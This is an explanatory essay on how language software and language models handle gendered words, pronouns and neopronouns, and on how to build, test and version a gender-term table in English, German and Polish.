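When a word is missing, a program can also leave a person out of its analysis. Cao and Daumé tested this with coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. Their 95 documents were Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction. Of the pronouns, 27 per cent were forms of "he", 20 per cent of "she", 35 per cent of "they" and 18 per cent neopronouns. Some people in the texts change their name or pronouns partway through.

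The best of the five public programs run on the documents had an F-score of 34 per cent. One of the five had scored 60 per cent on a standard test, but fan fiction and magazine articles may be harder for reasons unrelated to gender, so the gap is weak evidence.

Cao and Daumé's simpler measure is more convincing. It checks whether each program detected a pronoun at all, even if the program then linked the pronoun to the wrong person.

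| Pronouns | Share that the programs noticed |
|---|---|
| he, she | at least 95% |
| they | about 90% on average |
| neopronouns | about 13% on average |

Two of the five programs detected no neopronouns. A program that finds pronouns by checking a fixed list will miss any that the list omits. If a search engine uses such a program to rank pages by how often they mention a person, it will miss most mentions of someone who uses "xe".

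People also rely on binary pronouns. In another experiment, Cao and Daumé gave online workers passages from Wikipedia with one pronoun and two names, and asked which name the pronoun referred to. They then hid different signs of gender by replacing "he" and "she" with forms of "they", "xey" or "ze", reducing first names to initials, replacing words such as "sister" with "sibling", and deleting titles such as "Mrs."

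Replacing the pronouns with neutral ones sharply lowered the workers' accuracy. Hiding the other signs of gender as well made almost no difference after that. Hiding only gendered nouns or titles had no significant effect, although only 49 per cent of the passages contained such a noun and 3 per cent a title. The workers may also have stumbled over unfamiliar pronouns, so the drop may not come entirely from lost gender information. But programs trained on answers that people reached by matching "he" and "she" to names will learn to depend on the same match.

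### Do newer models misgender people less?

Dev and colleagues tested whether BERT, a language model from 2018, would keep using a pronoun it had just seen. A typical item was "Alex went to the hospital for xir appointment", followed by a sentence whose missing first word should be "xe". The test used 919 first names with little or no link to one gender. BERT predicted "he" after "his" 86 per cent of the time, "she" after "her" 79 per cent and "they" after "their" 52 per cent. It never predicted "xe" or "ze", because neither is a single unit in its vocabulary.

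A later benchmark, MISGENDERED, gave models a person's pronouns ("Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself") and asked them to fill in the right form. The models of that time were right for 75.9 per cent of binary pronouns, 31.0 per cent of forms of "they" and 7.6 per cent of neopronouns, according to *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025). Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the neopronoun score to between 45 and 65 per cent, which suggests that much of the failure came from unfamiliarity with neopronouns.

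Tang and colleagues repeated and extended the test with GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models. They found clear improvement, especially on "he", "she" and "they", but results for neopronouns remained uneven, and first names still influenced most of the models.

In their new task, the model was given a sentence such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and had to label the person male, female or non-binary. The expected answer depended only on the pronoun, so "she" counted as female and a neopronoun as non-binary. This can detect whether a model ignores a pronoun in favour of a name, but the scoring repeats the mistake of reading gender from pronouns. Five of the 19 non-binary people in the survey by Dev and colleagues use "she" and three use "he", so the test would mark the correct label for any of them as an error.

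*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) compares models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and finds that most have roughly the same order of difficulty with pronouns. "He" and "she" are easiest, followed by "they", then "xe", "ze" and "ey", and finally "ae", "co", "e", "thon" and "vi". Nearly all the models tended to replace neopronouns with "he" or "she". A few, such as Claude 3 and GPT-4, sometimes used "they" instead, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so most often. "They" avoids calling the person a man or a woman, but it is still not the pronoun given in the text. *GRUFF* (2026) studies whether models keep to a given pronoun in German.

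*ProText* tests whole passages, using 640 short texts written by 100 people. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the texts as journalism or as humour. When a text used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the main person in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. They made this mistake much more often when the text used "they" or no pronoun, because they added "he" or "she", usually following stereotypes. One text called a Mrs. Thompson "they" throughout, and the rewrite changed this to "she", except inside a quotation.

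The models sometimes replaced singular "they" with a plural. A writer who had met "Mr. Jackson next door" added that "They seem fine", and Gemini wrote about "the Jacksons" instead. A roofer referred to as "they" became "these guys".

The benchmark leaves out combinations such as "mom" with "he" because its writers found them confusing, so it does not test how models treat a trans man whose children still call him "mom". All the models tested are also well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may make fewer of these mistakes.

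### Why lists of names fail

Programs often guess gender from a first name, using a list of names and their usual genders. These lists fail trans and non-binary people for several reasons.

A list based on birth records links a name to the sex recorded at birth, so it will give the wrong gender for a trans man who has kept his first name. If he has changed it, older documents may still show his previous name, which many trans people call a deadname. A program that matches records by name and gender may treat the old and new records as belonging to different people. Cao and Daumé describe a system that reads CVs and misses the earlier jobs of a candidate who has changed his pronouns.

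The list may not contain a person's chosen name. Many non-binary people in Western countries choose names that are single letters or ordinary words, often from nature. Respondents to the survey by Dev and colleagues found that a program for detecting names did not recognise "A Boyd" as a person. They feared that an employer's software would reject an application for having no name.

Even when a list includes a name, it usually labels the name only "male" or "female". Dev and colleagues cite Genderify, a service that claimed to work out a person's gender from a name, email address or username. It had no correct answer for a non-binary person.

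A high overall score can hide these errors. Suppose a database holds 10,000 people, 100 of whom are trans or non-binary, and a list is right for 98 per cent of the others but for only 30 of those 100. The list is right for 97.3 per cent of people overall, but its error rate is 70 per cent for trans and non-binary people, 35 times the 2 per cent rate for everyone else.

The assumption behind these lists is widespread in research. Of the papers in Cao and Daumé's review that dealt with social gender and could be judged on the point, 94.5 per cent treated a person's gender as fixed, most often by looking up names or assuming it matched the person's old posts. Only two of 56 papers on English considered singular "they" or neopronouns. The Trans Journalists Association's *Stylebook and Coverage Guide* (2023), by contrast, tells reporters not to guess anyone's gender or pronouns.

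### Would more rows close the gap?

Adding the missing words helps with some tasks. For example, a coreference program with "xe" and "xem" on its list can at least detect them. But each kind of missing word also raises a problem that adding a row to the table does not solve.

"They" is easy to add to a word list, but its meaning is hard to interpret. It usually refers to several people or things, and when it refers to one person, that person is often unknown or hypothetical, as in "someone left their umbrella". Counting every "they" as a mention of a non-binary person would therefore be wrong nearly every time. Telling the uses apart requires context, and BERT did this only moderately well. Dev and colleagues trained one classifier to tell singular "they" from plural "they", and another to tell "he" from plural "they", with the pronouns hidden. On new sentences with plural "they", the first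 was right 67.7 per cent of the time and the second 83.3 per cent. The singular examples came from a wiki about non-binary topics and the plural ones from Wikipedia, so differences in style should have made the first task easier.

Anyone can coin a neopronoun, so there is no fixed number of them. Tang and colleagues list eight sets. Even a known pronoun can have several sets of forms. "Ze" goes with "zir" in their table but with "hir" in one example from Dev and colleagues, and the possessive of "xe" may be "xyr" or "xir". A list that included only one set would miss half the forms of the other.

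Many neopronouns are spelled like other words. "Em" can also be the length of a dash, "co" is short for "company", and one "Zir" in Wikipedia is part of the name of a village in the Struma Valley. If a program flagged every match, most would not refer to people. The program could require further evidence, such as a nearby statement of someone's pronouns, but a word list alone cannot provide it.

The list already has the words that most trans women and men need. People usually refer to a trans woman as "she", and she may be a "daughter", an "aunt" or a "chairwoman". Moving "trans woman" from the feminine column to a separate one would imply that trans women are not women. The harm to a trans woman comes mainly from other sources, such as a name list that assigns her "he" or a table that marks "prostate" as male.

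Many tables already have a "neutral" column next to the feminine and masculine ones, but a column for non-binary people would serve a different purpose, because "non-binary" states a person's gender and "parent" leaves it unstated. If a table puts both kinds of word in one column, a text full of "staff" and "parents" will seem to represent non-binary people well.

Even a separate non-binary column would treat many genders as one. Dev and colleagues warn against a single third category, and one of their respondents wrote that treating "nonbinary" as a distinct third gender is also a form of erasure. The 19 respondents could give any number of answers when asked their gender, and they gave 41 in total. Fourteen chose "non-binary", six "agender" (having no gender), three "woman" and two "man", and one wrote "demi-boy".

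Words from other cultures fit such columns even less well. One respondent pointed out that people in Thailand commonly use "kathoey" for trans people without offence, but that its usual English translation, "ladyboy", is insulting.

### Separate lists of identity terms

One alternative is to leave the list of gendered words as it is and put identity terms, such as "transgender" and "genderfluid", in a separate list. Writers use "she" and "uncle" to refer to someone, often without meaning to comment on gender, but they use "genderfluid" when gender is the subject. A program that swaps or neutralises words should therefore change words like "she" and leave identity terms alone. Replacing "non-binary" with a supposedly neutral word would delete the information the writer meant to give.

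A separate list also lets researchers check how a model treats the people on the list. Dev and colleagues needed one to find the hostile associations described above. Their list has seven terms: transgender, queer, nonbinary, genderqueer, genderfluid, bigender and two-spirit. They call these "nonbinary words", although many transgender people are women or men, and "queer" often describes sexuality. Using the list to count mentions of non-binary people will therefore count others as well.

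The argument against such lists is that they make people easier to find. Respondents to the survey wrote that social media sites already flag LGBTQ posts more often than others, and they feared programs that could link a person's accounts and reveal that they are trans. They also worried that governments could use language software to enforce policies against trans people, for example when checking passports. Most of these are fears about what could happen, and they come from 19 people, nearly all of them white, who all knew something about AI. But some of the danger is real, because word filters have removed harmless pages about gay people from training data.

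Such a filter cannot distinguish insults from ordinary use. Seaborn and colleagues point out that queer communities sometimes reclaim hostile words, and that programs built with good intentions then label their conversations toxic. "Queer" was long used as an insult, but Dev and colleagues include it as a neutral identity term. A list without notes on usage could be used just as easily to block a community's language as to study it.

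The risk depends heavily on the text being searched. Counting "nonbinary" in a million anonymous web pages shows how often writers use the word, but searching a company's staff emails for it produces a list of people who may not have told their employer about their gender. The Trans Journalists Association tells reporters never to out a source and not to draw unnecessary attention to a trans person's gender, and a program that labels named people by identity terms can do both.

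## How should a gender-term table be built, and can it ever be complete?

Anyone building a gender-term table should decide what it is for before collecting words, because counting gendered words, swapping them and replacing them with neutral ones each require different rows.

| Purpose | Rows to include | Rows to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Counting mentions of women and men | Every pronoun, noun and title that states a person's gender, with all its spellings and plurals | Words that only suggest a gender, such as "nurse"; animals |
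| Swapping feminine and masculine words | Pairs that work in both directions, with two rows each for "her" and "his" | Words without a true counterpart |
| Rewriting in neutral wording | Words with an accurate neutral alternative, such as "policeman" | Words whose gender the writer wants to state, such as "trans woman" |

A table that suits one purpose can fail at another. *Do language models practice what they preach?* lists 52 role nouns in neutral, feminine and masculine columns for a study of language reform. It pairs "barman" with "bargirl" and gives "cow herder" as the neutral form of "cowboy" and "cowgirl". A program that used this table to swap genders would replace "barman" with "bargirl", which in some places means a woman paid to keep customers company. A program that used it to make text gender-neutral would replace "cowboy" with "cow herder" even when the cowboy is a rodeo performer.

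Once the purpose is clear, the work can go in this order:

1. Write the purpose at the top of the file, along with the variety of English it covers and the definition of a gendered word.
2. Collect candidate words from a dictionary, from a sample of the text the table is for, and from an embedding.
3. Give each sense of a word its own row.
4. Have two people fill in the rows separately, and a third settle their disagreements.
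5. Ask people whom the terms describe to check the rows about them.
6. Test the table on text that played no part in step 2.
7. Publish the whole table with a version number and the reasons for the difficult choices.

### Filling in the columns

Most of the columns below appear in earlier tables. The main addition is the "basis" column, which separates words gendered by meaning, such as "aunt", from words with only a gender association, such as "nurse". A third value, "convention", is for words that some speakers use for only one gender and others do not.

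| Form | Sense | Gender | Basis | Counterpart | Neutral alternative | Source, year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chairman | man who leads a board or meeting | masculine | meaning | chairwoman | chairperson | *Do language models practice what they preach?*, 2024 |
| actor | performer of any gender | unspecified | none | none | actor | Bartl and Leavy, 2022 |
| actor | male performer | masculine | convention | actress | actor | Cao and Daumé, 2019 |
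| nurse | person who cares for the sick | unspecified | association with women | none | nurse | Bartl and Leavy, 2022 |
| menopause | end of menstruation | not a person | association with women | none | menopause | Bartl and Leavy, 2022 |
| they | several people or things | unspecified | none | none | they | Dev and colleagues, 2021 |
| they | one person | unspecified | meaning | none | they | Dev and colleagues, 2021 |
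| Mx. | title | unspecified | meaning | none | Mx. | Bartl and Leavy, 2022 |
| lion | animal of the species | unspecified | none | none | lion | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 |
| lion | male of the species | masculine | convention | lioness | lion | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 |

The year shows how old the evidence is. A working table also needs the date somebody last checked each row. A cell should contain "none" where no counterpart exists and be blank only if nobody has looked for one.

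"Chairman" is masculine here, even though some organisations use the title for a woman. This follows Bartl and Leavy's argument about "businessman", which WordNet defines as a person in business. That definition probably dates from a time when speakers used the word for business people of all genders. Bartl and Leavy argue that "businessman" has become specific to men now that "businesswoman" and "business person" are common, so the generic definition is out of date. "Chairman" has similar alternatives. A table for old company rules or minutes would need a second row for "chairman" as a post that anyone can hold.

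"Actor" has moved in the opposite direction, and compilers disagree about it. *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (2019) pairs it with "actress". *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* (2021) puts it on a list of masculine English nouns. *Is Machine Learning Speaking My Language?* (Matthews, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes it among 32 occupation words that ideally would lean towards neither gender. If a table gives "actor" two rows, one for each sense, a project can choose a sense and report its choice.

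Classifying "actor" as either masculine or neutral can distort a count of women and men. Counting it as masculine adds some women to the total for men. Counting it as neutral while "actress" counts as feminine will make a theatre review seem to mention mostly women. Leaving out both words avoids the distortion but misses some people.

The table includes "nurse" so that the next editor can see that someone considered the word and decided it was not gendered. Its association with women goes in the basis column, and the gender column stays "unspecified", so anyone who copies only the first few columns will not mistake a stereotype for part of the word's meaning.

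"Menopause" names a stage of life, so it cannot mark a person as female. A gender-term table should list the basis for its gender as association, because not everyone who goes through menopause is a woman.

Singular and plural "they" look identical in text, so a counting program should skip both rows, while a rewriting program needs the singular row to replace "he or she". Both rows are marked "unspecified" because the pronoun does not indicate a person's gender.

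"Mx." has no counterpart in the table because a program that changed it to "Mr." would overwrite a title somebody chose. For the same reason, "Mx." is a poor automatic replacement for "Mrs." before a real woman's name, and deleting the title is safer. The table also needs the spelling without a full stop, which is common in Britain.

"Lion" usually means any member of the species and is clearly male only when "lioness" appears nearby. A project about people can drop both rows, but one about animals in children's books would have to work out each lion's sex from the story.

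### What an embedding can do, and what people must do

In step 2, an embedding can suggest words that nobody thought of. The nearest neighbours of "mom" will probably include "mum" and "mums", both missing from the 2016 list. They may also include "toddler" and "babysitter". An embedding cannot reliably separate meaning from association, so people have to do the later steps. A language model can also suggest words and define them, but the compilers should check each definition against a dictionary or a real sentence.

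Two careful readers with good dictionaries can settle most of the rows for family words and job titles. Identity terms are harder for them to judge, because a dictionary may be out of date or fail to mention that a word is an insult in some settings. It helps to ask several of the people these terms describe, early enough that they can reject a column as well as correct a row. If they disagree, the table should record the disagreement in a note, because a majority vote would hide it.

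### The case against calling a list complete

English has no fixed stock of gendered words. Anyone can make a new one by adding "-woman" to a noun, and *Do language models practice what they preach?* includes "ambulancewoman" and "point-woman", which many dictionaries would leave out. Existing words also change, as "businessman" and "actor" have, so a list that was correct in 1970 would now be wrong about both.

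Bartl and Leavy add that hand-made lists often depend on the value judgements of whoever compiled them. The noun list in *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* labels not only "uncle" but also "chauffeur", "mate" and "samurai" as masculine, and not only "niece" but also "nanny" as feminine. The words come from a labelled collection of sentences, so the context may have justified some of these choices, but someone who reuses the list doesn't get the sentences.

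Their third objection is that terms missing from the list drop out of the analysis. Suppose a British and an American newspaper each mention women 1,000 times, and 50 of those mentions are "mum" in the first and "mom" in the second. A count based on a list with only "mom" will find 950 mentions in the British paper and 1,000 in the American one. The British paper will seem to mention women 5 per cent less often, and nothing in the output will show that the difference comes from the list.

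### The case for a short, fixed list

A short, public word list makes a count easier to repeat than a long one does. Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (2023), in *The Gender-GAP Pipeline*, built a program at Meta that counts gendered nouns in 55 languages. They started from about ten common English nouns each for masculine, feminine and unspecified gender, such as "father", "mother" and "parent", in the singular and plural. The program divides the number of matches in each class by the total number of words, a calculation other researchers can repeat exactly.

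Even this small list had matches in about 10 to 13 per cent of the samples, averaged over the languages. The English results differed between three collections of text.

| Text in English | Feminine nouns, share of all words | Masculine nouns, share of all words |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES (sentences from Wikipedia) | 0.121% | 0.065% |
| NTREX (news) | 0.166% | 0.203% |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 0.120% | 0.115% |

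These figures don't measure how often women and men are mentioned, because they leave out pronouns, which make up many of the references to both. The counts can also be small. If NTREX's 1,997 sentences average 25 words, the table's percentages amount to about 83 feminine and 101 masculine nouns, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

To test whether shorter lists change the result, Matthews and colleagues replaced the ten definitional pairs of the 2016 study with seven and cut its 327 occupations to 32, then measured gender bias in an embedding of the English Wikipedia with both versions. The difference between the scores was not statistically significant. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the shorter lists give the same result, because a test on 32 words can easily miss a real difference.

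Errors are also easier to see in a short list. *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* prints all of its 22 noun pairs, plus "he" and "she", on a single page, where a reader can quickly notice that the plural of "hero" is misspelled "heros". A program using the list as printed would miss every "heroes", but anyone can correct the spelling and run the count again. The same mistake among the 6,449 entries of the long 2016 list could go unnoticed for years.

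A short list is good enough for comparing similar texts in the same language, such as one newspaper in two years, because it misses roughly the same words in both. It is a poor choice for comparing dialects or communities with different vocabularies, and it is no use to an editor who wants to find every gendered word in a document.

### Estimating how many words are missing

Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey of ways to judge what a database leaves out, describes their solution, called mark and recapture. A biologist catches seven fish, marks them and puts them back. The next day she catches more, and 40 per cent of them have marks. If the second catch is typical of the lake, the seven marked fish are about 40 per cent of the total, so the lake has roughly 7/0.4,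 or 17, fish.

Two lists of gendered words can stand in for the two catches:

estimated total = (words on list A × words on list B) / words on both

Suppose list A has 400 words, list B has 300, and they share 150. Half of B's words are also on A, which suggests that A has half of all gendered words and that the total is 800. The two lists contain 550 different words, so about 250 gendered words are on neither.

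| Relation between the lists | Shared words | Estimated total | Estimated to be on neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 150 | 800 | 250 |
| B partly copied from A | 240 | 500 | 40 |
| Independent, but both include all the common words | 233 | 515 | 48 |

The second row shows the effect of copying. If the compiler of B took some words from A, the lists might share 240 words, and the estimated total would fall to 500. The combined list of 460 words would then seem nearly complete, but if the true total is still 800, it lacks 340. Lists of gendered words are especially prone to this error because so many of them are based on the 2016 files.

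The error in the third row is harder to spot because the lists were compiled honestly. Suppose 200 of the 800 words are common ones, such as "mother", that any compiler would include. Both lists have all of these, but list A has 200 of the 600 rare words and list B has 100. By chance they will share about 33 rare words, or 233 words in all, so the estimate will be 515 instead of 800. Estimating the rare words separately gives 200 × 100 / 33, or about 600, which is correct.

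The estimate can also be too high. If one list is mostly family words and the other is mostly job titles, they will share few words, and the small overlap will make the estimate too high. Wrong entries have the same effect. If 60 of B's 300 words are mistakes like "deer" and none of them is on A, deleting them lowers the estimate from 800 to 640. Both lists therefore need to follow the same definition, and a compiler should clean them before calculating the estimate.

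According to the survey, mark and recapture works only if the samples come from the real world, not from the database itself. For gendered words, that means drawing at least one sample from text instead of from another list. Later versions of the method estimate what is missing from databases that many volunteers edit. In a test on Wikidata, the database run by the organisation behind Wikipedia, these estimates converged on the true number for five of the eight categories. An estimate of missing words is best reported as a rough guide, with the two lists named.

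### Checking a sample of text by hand

Reading a sample of real text is slower but more reliable. Without looking at the table, a reader marks every gendered word in random passages from the kind of text the table is for. Comparing the marks with the table gives two measures of recall.

Suppose a reader marks 600 gendered words in a sample of 20,000, and these are occurrences of 70 different words. The table includes 49 of the 70, or 70 per cent. Those 49 account for 564 of the 600 occurrences, or 94 per cent, because most of the occurrences are pronouns and common family words. The 94 per cent figure matters for counting, but the 70 per cent figure is a better guide for an editor. It is also less certain because it is based on only 70 words, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 59 to 81 per cent.

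The reader can miss words too, so a second person should mark the same passages separately. If one finds 600 occurrences, the other finds 590 and they agree on 580, mark and recapture gives an estimated total of about 610, which is also the number they have found between them. This suggests that they missed few occurrences through carelessness. But if both readers think of "chairman" as neutral, neither will mark it and the estimate will not count it, so the definition from step 1 has to cover such words.

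The sample also gives precision, if the reader marks the false alarms among the words the table flagged. These results apply only to the kind of text sampled. A table that finds 94 per cent of the gendered words in news reports may find far fewer in fan fiction.

In this limited sense, a table can be nearly complete for one kind of text at one date. The missing words will mostly be rare, and the builder can add those found in the sample. A fair test of the expanded table then requires new passages.

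### Versions and records

When Antoniak and Mimno traced the seed lists in 18 papers, they sometimes could not tell which list a team had used in which experiment. In more than one project, the paper and the other sources contradicted each other. They advise giving each list its own label and using that label wherever the results appear. They also recommend keeping full lists accessible, with a warning where needed, even when the lists contain slurs.

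A label such as "version 1.2" is enough to identify a table if the builders never change a version after publishing it. Each new version should come with a list of the rows that changed and the reasons. Deleted rows are worth keeping in a separate file, since someone will eventually propose them again.

Updating a table breaks comparisons over time unless someone recounts the old text. Suppose version 1 matches 2,000 gendered words in a newspaper's 2025 articles, and version 2, which has more rows, matches 2,415 in its 2026 articles. That looks like a rise of 21 per cent. If version 2 matches 2,300 in the 2025 articles, the real rise is 5 per cent, and the rest of the apparent rise came from the new rows. A project that keeps both versions gets an up-to-date table and a consistent series.

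### Languages with grammatical gender

In Polish and German, every noun has a grammatical gender, including nouns for objects. *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (2020) gives the example of the fork, which is feminine in German ("Gabel") and masculine in Spanish ("tenedor"). A gender-term table for such a language needs one column for the noun's grammatical gender and another for the gender of the person it refers to.

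| Word | Language | Meaning | Grammatical gender | Gender of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tante | German | aunt | feminine | feminine |
| Mädchen | German | girl | neuter | feminine |
| Person | German | person | feminine | any |
| Wissenschaftler | German | scientist | masculine | a man, or anyone |
| wujek | Polish | uncle | masculine | masculine |
| rodzic | Polish | parent | masculine | any |
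| osoba | Polish | person | feminine | any |
| śliwka | Polish | plum | feminine | not a person |

"Wissenschaftler" ("scientist" or "scientists") is the hardest row to fill in. *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language* (Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) explains that German speakers use masculine nouns both for men and for people in general. "Wissenschaftler" means men in a sentence about a panel of three "Wissenschaftler" and one "Wissenschaftlerin" (a female scientist), but it may mean anyone in a sentence about "Wissenschaftler" who disagree about a theory. A table can list both senses, but it can't show which one a given sentence uses.

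The researchers therefore had people read whole texts. They took news agency reports from 2006 to 2020, before the agency announced that it would use gender-neutral language, and added articles from three magazines. In 261 texts, annotators marked every word that would have to change in a gender-inclusive version, including articles and adjectives that agree with the noun. On average, they marked less than 1 per cent of the words. The news reports averaged 266 words, so a typical one would need at most two or three changes.

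German has several ways of showing a person's gender, and each needs different treatment in a table. "Tante" and "Onkel" are separate words, as in English. Most nouns for jobs form the feminine by adding "-in" to the masculine, so a rule can generate the feminine forms. Nouns made from adjectives and verbs show gender only through the article and endings, and only in the singular. "Die Studierenden" (the students) is neutral, but a single student is "der Studierende" or "die Studierende". The table has to list singular and plural separately, because a neutral alternative may exist for only one of them.

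Polish also marks gender in adjectives and verbs. "They walked" is "szli" for men or mixed groups and "szły" for women. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (Wróblewska and Żuk, 2025) gives the phrase "niemiecka polityk, Ursula von der Leyen", where the feminine adjective "niemiecka" (German) modifies the masculine noun "polityk" (politician), which here refers to a woman. Listing every verb and adjective in a table is impractical, so software needs grammar rules or a language model to handle agreement.

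Wróblewska and Żuk built their resource from rewritten texts instead of a word list. Two annotators separately rewrote legal acts, news, stories and transcripts in gender-inclusive Polish, and a third person reviewed the results. The annotators left nouns like "rodzic" and "wujek" alone and changed masculine nouns only where these did not refer to men. Word-by-word agreement on where to make changes was between 87 and 90 per cent. Trained people with shared guidelines differed on about one word in ten, which is a reason to expect disagreement over individual rows in a table too.

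They then trained language models on some 23,500 examples from these texts. The best of them, the Polish model Bielik-11B, had an F-score of 0.5 out of 100 before training, measured on the words it should have introduced. Written guidelines raised that only to about 3. After training, the score was 68.7, with a precision of 73 per cent and a recall of 65. The score counts only exact word matches, so some acceptable alternatives count as errors. Larger models from late 2026 may need less training, but the result suggests that guidelines alone are a weak substitute for training on examples, at least in models of that size.

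Dictionaries can supply many of the Polish rows, but not all. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020) tested whether translation programs give professions the right gender, using a prepared list of word forms. For Polish translations that were not on the list, the study used a program that determines a word's grammatical gender from a dictionary. The online *Grammatical Dictionary of Polish* had no feminine form for 16 professions. The usual solution is to put "pani" (Mrs.) in front of the masculine noun, so the table needs phrases as well as single words.

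Embeddings are less helpful in languages with grammatical gender, such as Polish, than in English. *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) found that Polish word vectors group partly by grammatical gender. A program that predicted gender from them correctly identified 88 per cent of masculine forms. For the class that Polish grammar reserves for men and mixed groups, it identified 77 per cent of forms and wrongly put 155 of 918 in the class for objects. Someone who searches near "wujek" ("uncle") for more words for men will have to discard many other masculine words. Converting the text to dictionary forms before training can reduce the problem, because it removes the matching endings on articles and adjectives. The study of forks and other objects did this.

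Translating an English list is also difficult. Matthews and colleagues, whose team included speakers of nine languages, had to drop six of the ten definitional pairs from the 2016 study.

| Pair | Why the team dropped it |
|---|---|
| she-he | One word covers both in Wolof, Farsi and Urdu; German "sie" also means "they" and "you" |
| her-his | In French and Spanish, the word agrees with the thing owned, not with the owner |
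| gal-guy | Some languages have no equivalent, or only one word |
| Mary-John | Typical names differ between cultures |
| herself-himself | One word covers both in several languages |
| female-male | The words can be nouns or adjectives in many languages |

They added queen-king, wife-husband and madam-sir. They considered sister-brother but left it out because Chinese, Arabic and Wolof have different words for older and younger siblings. Two of the seven French pairs they kept share a word, because "fille" means both "daughter" and "girl".

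Muller and colleagues asked native speakers to translate their short list and reassign each word to a gender class. Spanish "padres" means both "fathers" and "parents", so it went into both the masculine and the unspecified class. If the program counts "padres" in both classes, a text about parents will raise the masculine count. That may explain part of the masculine lean the study reports for Spanish. Estonian needed seven times as many forms as the average language, because words such as the one for "woman" change their endings to express meanings like "of a woman" or "to a woman".

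The share of samples with a match ranged from about 2 per cent in Korean to as much as 46 per cent in Vietnamese, probably because Vietnamese speakers use family words such as "older sister" where English speakers say "I" and "you". It is reasonable to use this list to compare two collections of Korean text, but not to compare Korean with Vietnamese.

New forms are also entering these languages. In 2018 Germany introduced a third legal gender option, and some German writers now use forms such as "Lehrer\*innen" or "Lehrer:innen" to include teachers of all genders. A program that splits words at punctuation would split either one into "Lehrer" and "innen" (inside) and count a masculine noun. Wróblewska and Żuk left non-binary forms out of their Polish texts because no standard exists yet, but they chose a notation that can include them. In "urzędni\*k/czka/cze" (an official), the last ending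 is a candidate for the non-binary form.
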